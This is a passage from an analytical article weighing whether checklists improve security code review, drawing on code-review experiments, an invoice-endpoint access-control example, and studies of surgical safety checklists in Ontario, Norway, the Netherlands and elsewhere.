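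After the review, the researchers revealed that the study was about security, explained what a vulnerability is, and asked participants about their security knowledge and habits. They then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited anyone who hadn't found it to look again.

| | SQL injection | Unchecked quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
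| Found it in the first review | 52 | 14 |
| Found it only after the warning | 13 | 7 |
| Never found it | 15 | 45 |

After the warning, 20 of the 80 people who had missed the flaw in the code they reviewed found it. Those who found the SQL injection only the second time most often explained that they had needed a reminder to focus on security. One had been "looking mainly for good programming practices".

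This fits the mental attitude hypothesis, but the experiment can't show that the warning made the difference, because everyone who got the warning also got a second look. Reviewers who reread about 140 lines of code may notice something new just because they understand the code better. The security questions in between could also have helped. To isolate the warning's effect, the researchers would have needed to send a random half of these reviewers back to the code without the warning.

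The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug, which 70 of the 146 participants missed in the first review and nobody found in the second. If a second look were enough by itself, at least a few people would probably have found the bug. But people who have just heard that there is a vulnerability have little reason to look for or report other problems.

The warning also gave reviewers more information than a security reminder would. A reviewer who knows there is a flaw has a reason to keep searching and can be more confident about a suspicion. A few participants said they had noticed the SQL injection the first time but weren't sure it was a problem until they read the warning. In real code review, nobody can promise there is something to find. The 2022 experiment avoided these difficulties by giving separate groups different instructions before a single review.

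### What a reminder cannot teach

One objection is that a reminder can't supply knowledge a reviewer lacks. Sixty reviewers in the 2021 experiment never found their flaw, three times as many as found it after the warning. One reviewer who missed the SQL injection wrote, "I didn't know that this was a vulnerability."

Supporters of reminders can reply that a checklist doesn't supply the knowledge either, unless its items are as specific as the one that names MD5. A reviewer who reads "Does the program check its input?" still has to realise that a negative number could cause trouble. Training can supply that knowledge, and people who care about security have more reason to seek it out. The Michigan programme urged staff to prevent infections, but it also taught staff about them.

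Reviewers who missed the unchecked quantity blamed a lack of attention, or a focus on other aspects of the code, more often than a lack of knowledge or experience. This supports the case for attention, but they were explaining themselves after seeing the answer, and it is easier to admit to not paying attention than to not knowing. Reviewers also explained in eight comments that they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. The second review was only for people who thought they hadn't found the flaw, so some of these reviewers may never have looked again.

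Even if the warning caused all 20 late finds, it helped much more with one flaw than with the other. Of the reviewers who had missed the SQL injection, 46% found it after the warning, compared with 13% for the unchecked quantity. Inattention could therefore explain about half the misses for a textbook flaw, but most reviewers who missed the less familiar one needed more than a warning to find it.

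## The case that security review is judgement no list can supply

Even a reviewer who remembers to check a program's input has to work out what someone could gain by entering a negative number. Some security specialists think finding most serious flaws takes this kind of open-ended judgement, because nobody can write the answers down in advance. If they are right, we can learn little about code review from the success of checklists in surgery, because the two jobs involve different kinds of checking.

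### Why the sponge count works

The count of sponges, needles and instruments at the end of an operation has five features that make it a good checklist item:

- The team knows the correct state in advance: as many sponges must come out as went in.
- Someone can observe it at once, by counting.
- The answer is yes or no.
- The list of common failures is nearly complete, since most things a surgeon could leave behind are sponges, needles or instruments.
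- Nobody is trying to defeat the check.

People can still miscount, but everyone agrees what a correct count is. The list is nearly complete for this one item, but not for the surgical checklist as a whole.

### Security items that pass and fail

Some security items meet these conditions about as well as the sponge count does. A team can ban MD5 for passwords before anyone writes code. It can also ban secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from the source code, where anyone with a copy of the program could read them. A rule about who may see which records is much harder to put on a list.

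| Condition | No secrets in the source code | No MD5 for passwords | Users see only the records they should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct state known in advance | Yes | Yes | Only if someone has decided who should see what |
| Observable at once | Usually | Usually, though the setting may be in another file | Often not, because the flaw is a missing check |
| Yes or no answer | Yes | Yes | Only once the rule is clear |
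| Common failures nearly all listed | Mostly | Yes | No, because every program has its own rules |
| Nobody trying to defeat it | No | No | No |

Much written security advice fails the first condition. *Security Best Practices* (2022), an analysis of advice about internet-connected devices, found that many items only reword general principles. It arranges advice on a scale from desired outcomes, through principles and practices, to detailed standards, and recommends that governing bodies impose only practices and standards, because people can tell how to follow them. "Give users only the access they need" is a principle, and no one can confirm that it has been followed until someone has decided what each user needs.

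Reviewers can also miss a visible flaw because of what they assume about the code. One participant in the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues missed the line that chose MD5 because they expected another part of the software to set the algorithm. Real programs sometimes do set it elsewhere, so the reviewer has to check.

Some questions have no simple yes or no answer. Another participant, who found the log message that leaked users' details, commented that whether leaking the password hash was a vulnerability depended on how access to the logs differed from access to the database. If exactly the same people can read both, they learn nothing new about the hash from the log.

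No list of security failures is close to complete, either. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) observes that, after decades of fixing bugs, there are always more. An incomplete list can still be useful, as the surgical one is. But Adam Shostack, a security specialist who had never liked checklists, argues in Shostack + Friends' *Checklists and Information Security* (2012) that they make security look easy, so people may think they have done the right thing without addressing the problem in depth. His example is CardSystems, a payment processor that attackers broke into although it had the required security certification. One breach can't show whether certified companies do better or worse than uncertified ones.

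The last condition fails for all three items in the table, because security always involves an opponent. According to an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, this is the usual objection to security checklists, since attackers change tactics and companies that meet every requirement still suffer breaches. The article's counterargument is that fighter pilots and surgeons also face adaptive opponents.

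That reply is only partly convincing. A fighter pilot's checklist can confirm the state of the plane, but the pilot still has to decide what to do about the enemy. Similarly, an attacker cannot turn a "no" into a "yes" on the item about MD5, but can look for a weakness that isn't on the list. An opponent therefore does little to undermine the items that meet the other four conditions, but makes it riskier to rely on them alone.

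The items that fit best on a list are also the ones that least require a human reviewer. A program can search every change for the name of a banned algorithm or text that looks like an access key. A team that automates those checks, as Boorman's principles would suggest, leaves its reviewers with the questions that are hardest to put on a list.

### A login check that isn't enough

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a language model for code that lets customers view their invoices, and gets this:

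```python
@app.get("/invoices/<int:invoice_id>")
@login_required
def show_invoice(invoice_id):
    invoice = Invoice.query.get_or_404(invoice_id)
    return jsonify(invoice.to_dict())
```

The code defines an endpoint, an address at which the program accepts requests. The first line sets the address, which ends in an invoice number. The second rejects requests from anyone who hasn't logged in. The rest fetches the invoice with that number from the database and sends it back.

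The reviewer's checklist includes the item "Is authentication enforced?" The truthful answer is yes, because the second line enforces it. But a customer viewing invoice 1041 can change the number in the address to 1042 and read someone else's invoice. They could copy all the invoices with a short program that tries every number.

The item fails because it covers authentication, but the code is missing authorization. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* defines authentication as establishing who is making a request, and authorization as determining who can access a resource. Ordinary tests would probably miss the problem too, because a customer who logs in correctly sees their own invoice, and a visitor who hasn't logged in correctly sees nothing.

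A reviewer could find the flaw by reasoning like this:

1. Who can send this request? Any customer with an account.
2. What do they control? The invoice number.
3. What does the program do with it? It fetches that invoice, whoever it belongs to.
4. Which invoices should this customer see? Only their own.
5. Where does the program enforce that? Nowhere in this code, so unless another part of the system does it, customers can read each other's invoices.

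The fix is to search for an invoice that has the right number and also belongs to the person who has logged in:

```python
    invoice = Invoice.query.filter_by(
        id=invoice_id, customer_id=current_user.id
    ).first_or_404()
```

A general list can't supply the fourth step, because the reviewer has to know what the shop wants, and that isn't in the code. If the endpoint showed products instead of invoices, the original version would be fine, since any customer may look at any product. It would also be fine if only the shop's own bookkeepers had accounts.

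An advocate of checklists would say this list just needs a better item, such as "Does the code check that the record belongs to the user?" That item would catch the flaw, and it belongs on many lists because OWASP ranks broken access control as the top risk to web applications.

But suppose the shop starts selling to companies, and a company's accountant needs to see invoices for purchases by colleagues. Correct code no longer requires the invoice to belong to the person viewing it, so the answer to the new item is no. Someone has to decide whether the accountant should also see invoices from before they joined, or after they leave. The item is still valuable because it directs the reviewer to the right line of code and the right subject, but the reviewer can't learn from it what the rule should be.

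This example shows that a reviewer can complete a list honestly and carefully and still approve a serious flaw. Because it is invented, it can't show how often language models leave such checks out of their code or how often reviewers miss the omission.

### Bellovin's hashed passwords

The best-known version of this argument is *Security by Checklist*, a one-page magazine column from 2008 by Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who co-wrote the first book on firewalls. According to Braz and colleagues, his example is a piece of standard advice that can conflict with another security need.

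A checklist might remind a developer to hash passwords, which is usually good advice. But some systems use a method called challenge-response, which avoids sending the password over the network:

1. The server sends the user's device a random number, the challenge.
2. The device combines the challenge with the password and returns the result.
3. The server does the same calculation with its own copy of the password and checks that the results match.

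An eavesdropper can't reuse the response, because the next challenge will be different. But the server has to know the same secret as the user, and it can't do the calculation if it has kept only a hash of the password. The device could use the hash in its calculation too, but then the hash would become the secret, and a thief with the password file could log in without guessing any passwords. A similar problem arises when the two sides use the password to agree on a key for encrypting their conversation.

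The developer therefore has to decide which danger matters more, a stolen password file or someone listening in. The checklist question "Is the password hashed?" doesn't help with that decision, and a developer who changes the code to get a "yes" may break the protection against eavesdropping. Salting adds a random string to each password before hashing it. According to a CircleID (2012) article about a leak of LinkedIn passwords, this generally makes a stolen file harder to attack, but the conventional method doesn't work when both sides need to know a shared secret.

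By 1999, specialists had been arguing for years about whether a server could have good reason to store passwords in plain text. That year, one person complained on the Bugtraq mailing list that a media server had no reason to do so. Phillip Vandry answered that it did, and called the dispute an old one. Bellovin (1999) replied to Vandry's message.

The choice isn't always as stark as in Bellovin's example. Openwall, a software security project, describes a challenge-response design in which the server stores only a hash of a hash. To log in, the device must prove that it has the inner hash, which the server doesn't keep, so a thief can't log in with the stolen file alone. But a thief who has the file and also overhears one successful login can work out the inner hash with the same calculation the server uses to check the response. The design reduces the conflict without removing it, and the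 reviewer still needs to know which attacks to expect.

In Columbia University's *Author interview*, from 2016, Bellovin says that security starts with asking what you are protecting and against whom. He complains that checklists reflect "yesterday's technology and yesterday's threats". For instance, the standard rules for choosing a strong password go back to a 1979 paper, but even the strongest password doesn't help if its owner types it into a fake website.

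He also discusses the breach at the retailer Target, where attackers got in with the credentials of its heating and air conditioning contractor. They could then move around freely because Target had done little to divide up its network. Like the invoice code, the network accepted valid credentials but didn't limit what their holder could reach.

A little evidence from code review suggests that some flaws call for this kind of thinking. Braz and colleagues asked reviewers who had received a security reminder how they had found each flaw. Those who spotted MD5 mostly said they already knew it was unsafe, while those who spotted the leaky log message mostly said the code handled personal information that would be valuable to attackers. So reviewers recognised the first flaw from memory and found the second by thinking about what attackers would want. But this rests on a small number of comments,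 which reviewers wrote after the researchers had shown them the answers.

Bellovin's argument is also narrower than it may appear. In a message to a network operators' mailing list, Bellovin (2007) blamed security people "who use checklists -- and old ones at that -- in preference to thinking". The column accepts that a checklist can serve as a reminder, but not as a substitute for analysis. Gawande would have little reason to disagree, since he wants a short list so that experts can concentrate on the hard parts. Bellovin's examples show that a list can mislead someone who relies on it too heavily, but not how often this happens or whether the same person would do better without the list.

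### Items that ask for an explanation

Advocates of checklists have a good reply, which is that an item can be an open question. In the briefing before an incision, for example, a surgical checklist requires the surgeon to estimate how long the operation will take and how much blood the patient may lose. The list can't supply the answers, but it makes sure someone asks while there is still time to get more blood ready.

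Security Retentive's *The Checklist* (2008), a blog post prompted by Gawande's *New Yorker* article, reports great success with giving developers lists of common areas of concern. One item tells them to document how they handle authentication. They can't do that by ticking a box, and writing the explanation may make a gap obvious.

A security version of the surgeon's briefing might say "Name who could misuse this and how." For the invoice code, a useful answer would be "another customer, by changing the number in the address." Other yes-or-no items can be rewritten in the same way:

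| Yes-or-no item | Item that asks for an explanation | An answer that would expose a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Is authentication enforced? | Who can reach this code, and which records should each of them see? | Any customer can reach it, but they should see only their own invoices |
| Is the password hashed? | What could someone do with a stolen password file, or by listening to a login? | They could log in with the stolen hash, without knowing the password |
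| Does the program check its input? | What is the most profitable value a user could enter here? | A negative number |
| Are error messages logged? | Who can read this log, and what would they learn? | Support staff could read customers' personal details |

These items suit the way specialists say they find flaws. Braz and colleagues report that Weir and colleagues interviewed 12 industry experts about improving the security skills of mobile app developers, and found that many of the most effective techniques involve one person questioning another. The experts gave their opinions, and nobody measured how many flaws the techniques caught.

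This reply weakens the case against lists, but it also loses part of the sponge count's appeal, which is that anyone can see whether a count is complete. When asked to "Name who could misuse this and how", a reviewer in a hurry could write "hackers could attack it" about any program. A surgeon's colleagues can ask for a better answer, but a lone reviewer has nobody to do that unless the team has someone else read the answers.

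The new items also demand more knowledge. In *Checklists are for Experts*, David A. Wheeler argues that checklists can be very valuable to experts but can't replace knowledge and experience, though organisations are tempted to use them that way because experts are expensive. He allows that a list might sometimes work for non-experts if its items need no expert knowledge in simple cases. "No MD5 for passwords" could meet that condition, but "Name who could misuse this and how" probably couldn't, so the reviewers who most need help may get the least from that item.

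Training might teach reviewers this judgement, but Bellovin (2011), in *Security Think*, complains that security education is aimed at specialists instead of the people who build applications, and that even the specialists spend too much time on subjects like cryptography and too little on how to think about security. A reviewer who has never practised imagining an attack won't learn how from one checklist item.

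It is also unclear whether checklist items that ask for an explanation work in practice. The surgical study by Haynes and colleagues can't show how much the open questions contributed to its results. Braz and colleagues let reviewers answer each item only with "yes", "no" or "irrelevant", so they tested the kind of list that Bellovin criticises.

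## Did the surgical checklist itself reduce harm?

The eight hospitals in the 2009 study had plenty of help introducing the surgical checklist. Many other hospitals have since adopted it because a government told them to, often with much less help. If the checklist itself prevented most of the harm, patients at those hospitals should have benefited too.

### Ontario's 101 hospitals

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) asked the hospitals when they had introduced their checklists. They then compared patients' records from two three-month periods, one ending three months before each hospital introduced its checklist and the other starting three months after. They had usable data for 101 hospitals,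 which performed 109,341 operations in the first period and 106,370 in the second.

After adjustment for differences between the patients and their operations, the rate of death in hospital or within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the rate of complications fell from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. Readmissions and emergency department visits did not improve either. Among specific complications, unplanned returns to the operating room became less common, but blood clots in deep veins became more common.

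No single hospital had a significant change in deaths. Six had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more. Chance alone would produce about five significant results among 101 hospitals. Urbach and colleagues point out that, of the thousands of hospitals that have introduced checklists, some will improve by luck, and journals are more likely to publish those hospitals' results.

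In *Effect of surgical safety checklists on pediatric surgical complications in Ontario*, O'Leary, Wijeysundera and Crawford (2016) similarly compared 14,458 operations on children at 116 hospitals in the year to September 2009 with 14,314 in the year from October 2010. In each group, 590 operations led to a complication or death.

| Study | Outcome | Before | After | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
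|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals, 2009 | Death | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.53 |
| Eight hospitals, 2009 | Complication | 11.0% | 7.0% | 0.61 |
| Ontario, all ages | Death | 0.71% | 0.65% | 0.91 (0.80 to 1.03) |
| Ontario, all ages | Complication | 3.86% | 3.82% | 0.97 (0.90 to 1.03) |
| Ontario, children | Complication or death | 4.08% | 4.12% | 1.01 (0.90 to 1.14) |

### How much benefit Ontario leaves possible

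The odds ratios for 2009 in the table follow from the percentages:

- deaths: (0.8 / 99.2) / (1.5 / 98.5) = 0.53
- complications: (7.0 / 93.0) / (11.0 / 89.0) = 0.61

Both are far outside Ontario's intervals. At the earlier death rate, about 755 patients would have died after the operations in Ontario's second period. If the checklist had worked as well as the 2009 figures suggest, about 400 would have died. The adjusted rate for the second period gives about 690 deaths.

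Ontario's interval for the odds ratio for deaths runs from 0.80, which would mean about 150 fewer deaths in those three months, to 1.03, which would mean about 20 more. The best estimate is about 60 fewer, or one for every 1,700 operations, which would easily justify a list that takes a few minutes. The Ontario figures therefore suggest that the checklist did not halve deaths, but they are consistent with a smaller, worthwhile benefit.

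The plausible benefit is smaller for complications. Even at an odds ratio of 0.90, the checklist would prevent about one complication for every 270 operations, compared with one for every 25 in the 2009 study.

These intervals account only for chance. Something else could have made surgery in Ontario more dangerous over the same months and hidden a benefit from the checklist. Urbach and colleagues think this is unlikely because surgical results tend to improve over time, which would make the checklist look more effective than it was.

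Some critics have overstated what the fall in deaths shows. Longwoods' *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!* is a reply by four doctors and health officials, two of whom had led the Toronto site in the 2009 study. They wrongly took a P value of 0.07 for deaths in one of the Ontario analyses to mean 93% confidence that 70 people had died because their surgeons didn't use the checklist. A P value does not give the probability that the checklist would have saved those people. Another analysis, which also adjusted for neighbourhood income, gave a P value of 0.13.

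### Too many easy operations, or too little time?

The critics also complained that Ontario's figures include too many safe operations. About 61% were day cases and 20% were eye operations, and patients rarely die after either. Gawande, in *When checklists work and when they don't*, argues that this left the study too small to tell whether the 9% fall in deaths was real. He is right that the study was too small to confirm a 9% fall, but it was easily large enough to detect a fall of nearly half.

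Urbach and colleagues also looked separately at patients who stayed in hospital. Their death rate fell from 1.71% to 1.58%, again not a significant change, and the odds ratio for complications was 0.97 (0.92 to 1.02). Before the checklist, these patients died slightly more often than patients in the 2009 study, so a lower starting death rate does not explain the lack of a significant drop.

Another objection is that three months is too short for the checklist's effect to appear. Lucian Leape made this point in an editorial published with the Ontario results, according to MDedge's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes*. Gawande supports this by citing the US Veterans Administration, where deaths took three months to start falling after hospitals introduced the checklist with a day of team training, and then kept falling for a year.

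But the Ontario study's second period began three months after each hospital adopted the list, while the 2009 study resumed collecting data in the first week of use. If three months was too early to see a benefit, the 2009 result is harder to explain. Urbach and colleagues also tried longer and shorter periods and got similar results. The children's study ran until September 2011 and also found no benefit, although some hospitals had adopted a list before its baseline year ended, which would weaken the comparison.

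### Recorded use and observed use

Leape's main explanation was that Ontario's surgical teams often weren't using the list. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but a nurse from the same operating room often decided whether the team had completed it, and nobody audited the figures. Leape wrote that "gaming is universal" and that whoever fills in the form will make sure every box is ticked, as quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*. One of the critics in Longwoods, who had been surgeon-in-chief at Urbach's institution, recalled surgeons there who needed repeated reminders to take the list seriously.

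Researchers who have checked more closely have often found much lower figures:

- In the United Kingdom, observers found that teams complied with the checks before surgery in 55% of operations and with those after surgery in 9%, according to MDedge.
- At a Dutch hospital that had made the list compulsory, teams fully completed it for 39% of operations, as Urbach and colleagues report.
- In a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, staff left the list blank in 38% of emergency operations and marked the site in only 20%, according to *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, an audit from 2026.

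Only the British figures come from people watching operations. The other two rely on records, so they could still be too high.

Comparing operations where teams completed the checklist with operations where they didn't can give a misleading estimate of its effect. A team with a bleeding patient and no time is more likely to skip the list, and that patient is also more likely to die. At the Dutch hospital, when teams fully completed the list, the odds of death were 0.23 times the odds before the list existed. When teams skipped it altogether, the odds were 1.57 times as high as before. Urbach and colleagues think the difference between these patients explains much of the apparent harm from skipping the list. It would also exaggerate the apparent benefit of completing it.

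Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) answered their critics in a later article, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*. They said they had used the same methods as the studies that found large benefits, yet few people had considered that the checklist might not work very well. Many of its items, such as confirming the patient's identity, were already compulsory, and monitoring blood oxygen had been routine in North America for decades. They also doubted that a checklist could prevent half of all deaths after surgery, because earlier research suggested that even perfect care would prevent far fewer.

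Leape is probably right that many teams in Ontario used the list badly. But nobody watched them, so we can't tell how much this mattered. Teams in the 2009 study often missed steps too, yet complications fell. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), Leape said that he had "a very strong bias" in favour of surgical checklists and that he first thought something must be wrong with the Ontario study.

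The distinction matters less to a government deciding whether to require the checklist. Hospitals in Ontario got the checklist, and almost all of them said they had provided training or made some other special effort to introduce it, but their patients did about as well as before.

### A randomised trial in Norway

*Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, a BMJ debate by Urbach, Dimick and colleagues, reports that only one randomised trial of surgical checklists had been published by 2019. Randomised trials have become harder to run because hospitals must use the checklist in countries where it is national policy.

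In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues report a stepped-wedge trial in two Norwegian hospitals. They introduced a 20-item version of the checklist to five surgical specialties in random order, three to four weeks apart. The complication rate was 19.9% before the checklist was introduced and 11.5% afterwards in operations where teams completed all three parts.

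That figure leaves out 820 operations in which teams skipped some or all of the list. Urbach and Dimick object to this because those teams and patients may have been different from the rest. Including those operations raises the complication rate to 12.4%, still much lower than before. The two figures imply a rate of about 15% in the 820 operations. So either part of a list is better than none, or something else was also reducing complications.

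The mix of patients may explain the difference in complications. Orthopaedics was the first specialty to adopt the checklist, so it accounted for 55% of the operations with the checklist and 33% of those without. Orthopaedic patients had far fewer complications than heart and chest patients. When Haugen and colleagues adjusted for specialty, the patients' health, the date and other differences, the odds of a complication were still about half as high with the checklist (odds ratio 0.50, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71).

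This is the best evidence that the surgical checklist prevents complications in a rich country. But it comes from only five specialties, and the researchers did not measure how similar results were within each one, so the interval is probably too narrow. Surgeons, who knew whether they were using the checklist, also recorded some of the complications.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. The death rate fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could be due to chance (P = 0.15). It hardly changed at the larger hospital (1.4% to 1.3%) but fell from 1.9% to 0.2% at the smaller one.

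The trial also offers little evidence that the list works by changing a hospital's culture. In a parallel study, the same group found no improvement in safety culture, although teams said they coped better with complex situations when they used the list.

### A longer list in the Netherlands

Dutch researchers tried a more ambitious checklist called SURPASS, which follows the patient from before the operation until discharge. They reasoned that more than half of surgical errors happen outside the operating room. At six hospitals with high standards of care, the share of patients with a complication fell from 15.4% to 10.6%, and deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Neither rate changed at five comparison hospitals over the same period.

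The comparison makes a general improvement in Dutch surgery an unlikely explanation. But the researchers did not assign hospitals at random. SURPASS also requires far more of staff than the WHO list, so we can't infer the shorter list's effect from its results.

A later Norwegian study is harder to interpret. Storesund, Haugen and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical Efficacy of Combined Surgical Patient Safety System*, studied three departments that added the parts of SURPASS for before and after surgery to the WHO list they already used. Complications rose from 14.7% of operations to 16.5%. The result favoured the new lists only after adjustment for the date, the patients' health and other differences, with an odds ratio of 0.73 (0.54 to 0.98). Some adjustment was reasonable because complications were also rising in departments and hospitals without the new lists, but a benefit that appears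 only after adjustment is less convincing than one visible in the raw figures. Deaths did not change significantly.

Part of the rise may have come from better record-keeping. Recorded cases of malnutrition, for example, rose from 7 to 56. Staff who complete more checklists may notice and write down problems they used to miss, which would make a useful checklist look harmful.

The study also shows how hard it is to get people to complete long lists. The researchers provided teaching, coaching and regular reports on compliance, but clinicians completed all five pre-surgery lists in only 5.6% of operations.

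### Programmes with more support

South Carolina hospitals could join a programme that offered coaching, team training and support from other hospitals. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017) compares the hospitals that completed it with the rest of the state. In the 14 hospitals that completed the programme, the death rate after inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013, according to Mathias (2017). In the other 44, it rose from 3.5% to 3.71%.

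Deaths in the 14 hospitals fell by about 16%. Supporters often cite a 22% reduction, but the rest of that figure comes mostly from the rise in deaths at the other hospitals. Urbach and Dimick point out that deaths across the whole state did not change significantly. Hospitals that finish a demanding voluntary programme are probably different from those that don't join or drop out, and might have improved without it.

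Alex Haynes, who led the 2009 study, and Gawande took the other side in the BMJ debate. They wrote "We do not disagree" in response to the criticism that such studies may simply identify hospitals that were ready to improve. But they argued that even motivated teams need tools, and that the checklist is one of the best available.

Scotland's programme was compulsory, so its results can't be explained by only willing hospitals taking part. It included continuing support and local champions at every hospital. Haynes and Gawande cite a 2019 study by Ramsay and colleagues, who found a 39% fall in deaths after inpatient surgery and no such fall among patients who had no operation. This comparison makes a general improvement in hospital care a less likely explanation, but other improvements in surgery could still explain the fall. The checklist was only one part of a national safety programme.

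Scotland's yearly figures are also closer to Ontario's than the debate suggests. Gawande reports that Scotland's surgical death rate fell by an average of 0.06 percentage points a year in the three years after the checklist was fully in place. Ontario's rate also fell by 0.06 points between the two periods, whose midpoints were about nine months apart. Supporters count Scotland as a success while critics count Ontario as a failure, partly because Scotland's fall continued for years and Ontario's researchers stopped counting deaths.

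Gawande also cites the Veterans Administration programme, in which deaths fell by 18% across 74 hospitals compared with hospitals that had not taken part. Urbach and colleagues make a fair objection to results like this one: apart from the 2009 study, the studies with large benefits combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer list. (They wrote this before the Norwegian trial, which used standard lectures.)

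### A supported programme that made no difference

If a surgical checklist needed only support to work, Michigan's Keystone Surgery programme should have worked. It combined a checklist with efforts to improve each unit's safety culture, according to PSNet's *A checklist-based intervention to improve surgical outcomes in Michigan* (2015). It came from the same statewide effort that had reduced central-line infections.

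Reames and colleagues studied 64,891 patients at 29 hospitals, 14 of which took part. At those 14, rates of death, wound complications, surface infections and overall complications were similar before and after, according to Becker's ASC's *Checklists may not help improve surgical outcomes, study finds*. The central line checklist may have worked better because it targeted one type of infection, whereas patients can die after surgery for many reasons the surgical checklist doesn't address.

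Smaller studies have mixed results too. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American hospital programme with team training, monitoring and coaching. Infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but infections across all types of surgery hardly changed (3.13% to 2.96%), and deaths hardly changed either.

Recent reviews have not settled the disagreement. *Modifiable Perioperative Practices for the Prevention of Postoperative Complications After Cardiac Surgery* (2026) still links the checklist to fewer complications and deaths across many specialties.

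### Better practice without better outcomes

Two large randomised trials of other medical checklists measured both what staff did and what happened to patients, which the Ontario researchers couldn't do.

In the BetterBirth trial, Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues (2017) studied 120 health facilities in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. They randomly chose half to receive WHO's childbirth checklist and eight months of coaching. Observers watched nearly 4,900 births and recorded whether staff followed 18 essential practices. After two months, staff with the checklist followed 73% of the practices, compared with 42% at the other facilities. After a year, when the coaching had ended, the figures were 62% and 44%.

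The researchers then followed about 157,000 mothers and babies for the week after birth. In facilities with the checklist, 15.1% of births ended in the death of the mother or baby or a severe complication for the mother, compared with 15.3% in the other facilities. The relative risk was 0.99, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.83 to 1.18.

The CHECKLIST-ICU trial (2016) had a similar result in 118 intensive care units in Brazil. Half used a checklist on their daily rounds, set goals for each patient and had someone prompt the doctors to follow up. Staff in those units used gentler ventilator settings and fewer catheters, sedated fewer patients heavily and rated teamwork more highly. But the trial found no clear difference in deaths. In the checklist units, 32.9% of patients died in hospital, compared with 34.8% in the other units, and the adjusted odds ratio was 1.02 (0.82 to 1.26).

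These trials weaken the argument that a checklist will save lives as long as people use it. In BetterBirth, people used the checklist, at least while coaches were visiting, and observers confirmed that care had changed. The change may have been too small or faded too soon to prevent deaths, or the remaining deaths may have depended on things a checklist can't provide, such as the skill to revive a baby or a hospital close enough for an emergency operation.

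Neither trial involved surgery or software. But code reviewers could likewise complete more checks without finding more vulnerabilities, so experiments that count the flaws people find are more informative than records of completed checklists.

### What explains the different results

Ontario's hospitals may have had room to improve, although a popular explanation for their results is that they were already too good. PSNet's *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) notes that Ontario started at about the complication rates that earlier studies had ended with, and suggests that checklists may stop helping once complications are rare enough. But Ontario's rates were low partly because many of the operations were day cases, and deaths among patients who stayed in hospital were not especially rare. The Norwegian and Dutch hospitals also had high standards and still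 improved. A better measure of the room for improvement would be how often teams skipped important steps before the checklist was introduced, which the Ontario researchers could not see in patients' records.

The way each list arrived is more revealing:

| Programme | Help with introducing the list | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario | Varied, no team training required | Same hospitals earlier | No clear change |
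| Norway | Standard lectures | Specialties still waiting, in random order | Fewer complications, deaths unclear |
| Netherlands (SURPASS) | Almost a year of preparation | Five other hospitals | Fewer complications and deaths |
| South Carolina | Coaching and team training | Other hospitals in the state | Fewer deaths |
| Scotland | Local champions and monitoring | Patients without operations | Fewer deaths |
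| Veterans Administration | A day of team training | Other hospitals | Fewer deaths |
| Michigan | Safety culture programme | Other hospitals in the state | No clear change |

Surgical deaths have been falling for years, but that trend can't explain the whole pattern, because most of the favourable programmes in the table did better than some comparison group. Weak study designs probably made the benefits look larger than they were, but are less likely to account for them entirely. Only the Norwegian trial used random assignment, and it found a large effect on complications but no clear effect on deaths. The halving of deaths in the 2009 study is therefore a poor guide to what another hospital should expect.

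Support and staff willingness are the explanation that best fits the results, although Michigan is a clear exception. Most programmes with favourable results had staff who wanted the list, or people whose job was to help them use it. This could mean that the list works when teams use it properly, or that willing, well-supported teams improve with or without it. According to Casey, the South Carolina researchers call the checklist a "catalyst" for change that leaders and clinicians have to engage in themselves. No one has tested the support without the list, so nobody knows how much the list adds.

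Leape told PSNet that if he ran a state, he would ask the legislature for $10 million to introduce the surgical checklist. A software team that adds a checklist to its review form and counts the ticks is much closer to what Ontario did than to what Leape proposed. Unlike a hospital, though, the team could easily give some reviewers the checklist and others only a reminder, and compare what they find.

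## Does a checklist add anything to a security reminder?

In 2022, Braz and colleagues had reviewers check the sign-up page with the MD5 line and the leaky log message. Some reviewers got a security reminder, and others got the reminder and a checklist. This appears to be the only published experiment to measure what a security checklist adds to a reminder in code review. The researchers wrote the code themselves, so applying the results to AI-written code is an extrapolation.

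### Four sets of instructions

The change was 160 lines of Java, written from scratch so that nobody would have seen it before. Two security engineers reviewed it without being told about its two flaws, and each found both. Thirteen other people then tried the experiment, and the researchers used their comments to remove any other problems from the code.

The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts, social media, blogs, forums and mailing lists, without mentioning security. They gave $5 to charity for each valid response. Of the 150 people whose results they used, 106 had at least three years of professional programming experience and 97 reviewed code daily.

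Everyone worked alone online, in a tool designed to look like Gerrit, a popular program for code review. The researchers asked them all to take the review seriously and to assume that the code compiled and passed its tests. Each person also got one of four sets of instructions, chosen at random:

- **No instruction** (33 people): nothing about security.
- **Reminder** (41 people): a statement that the researchers were interested in security issues, with a definition of a vulnerability.
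- **Reminder and long checklist** (35 people): the same statement and definition, plus 22 questions and a request to work through every one.
- **Reminder and tailored checklist** (41 people): the same again, but with only seven questions.

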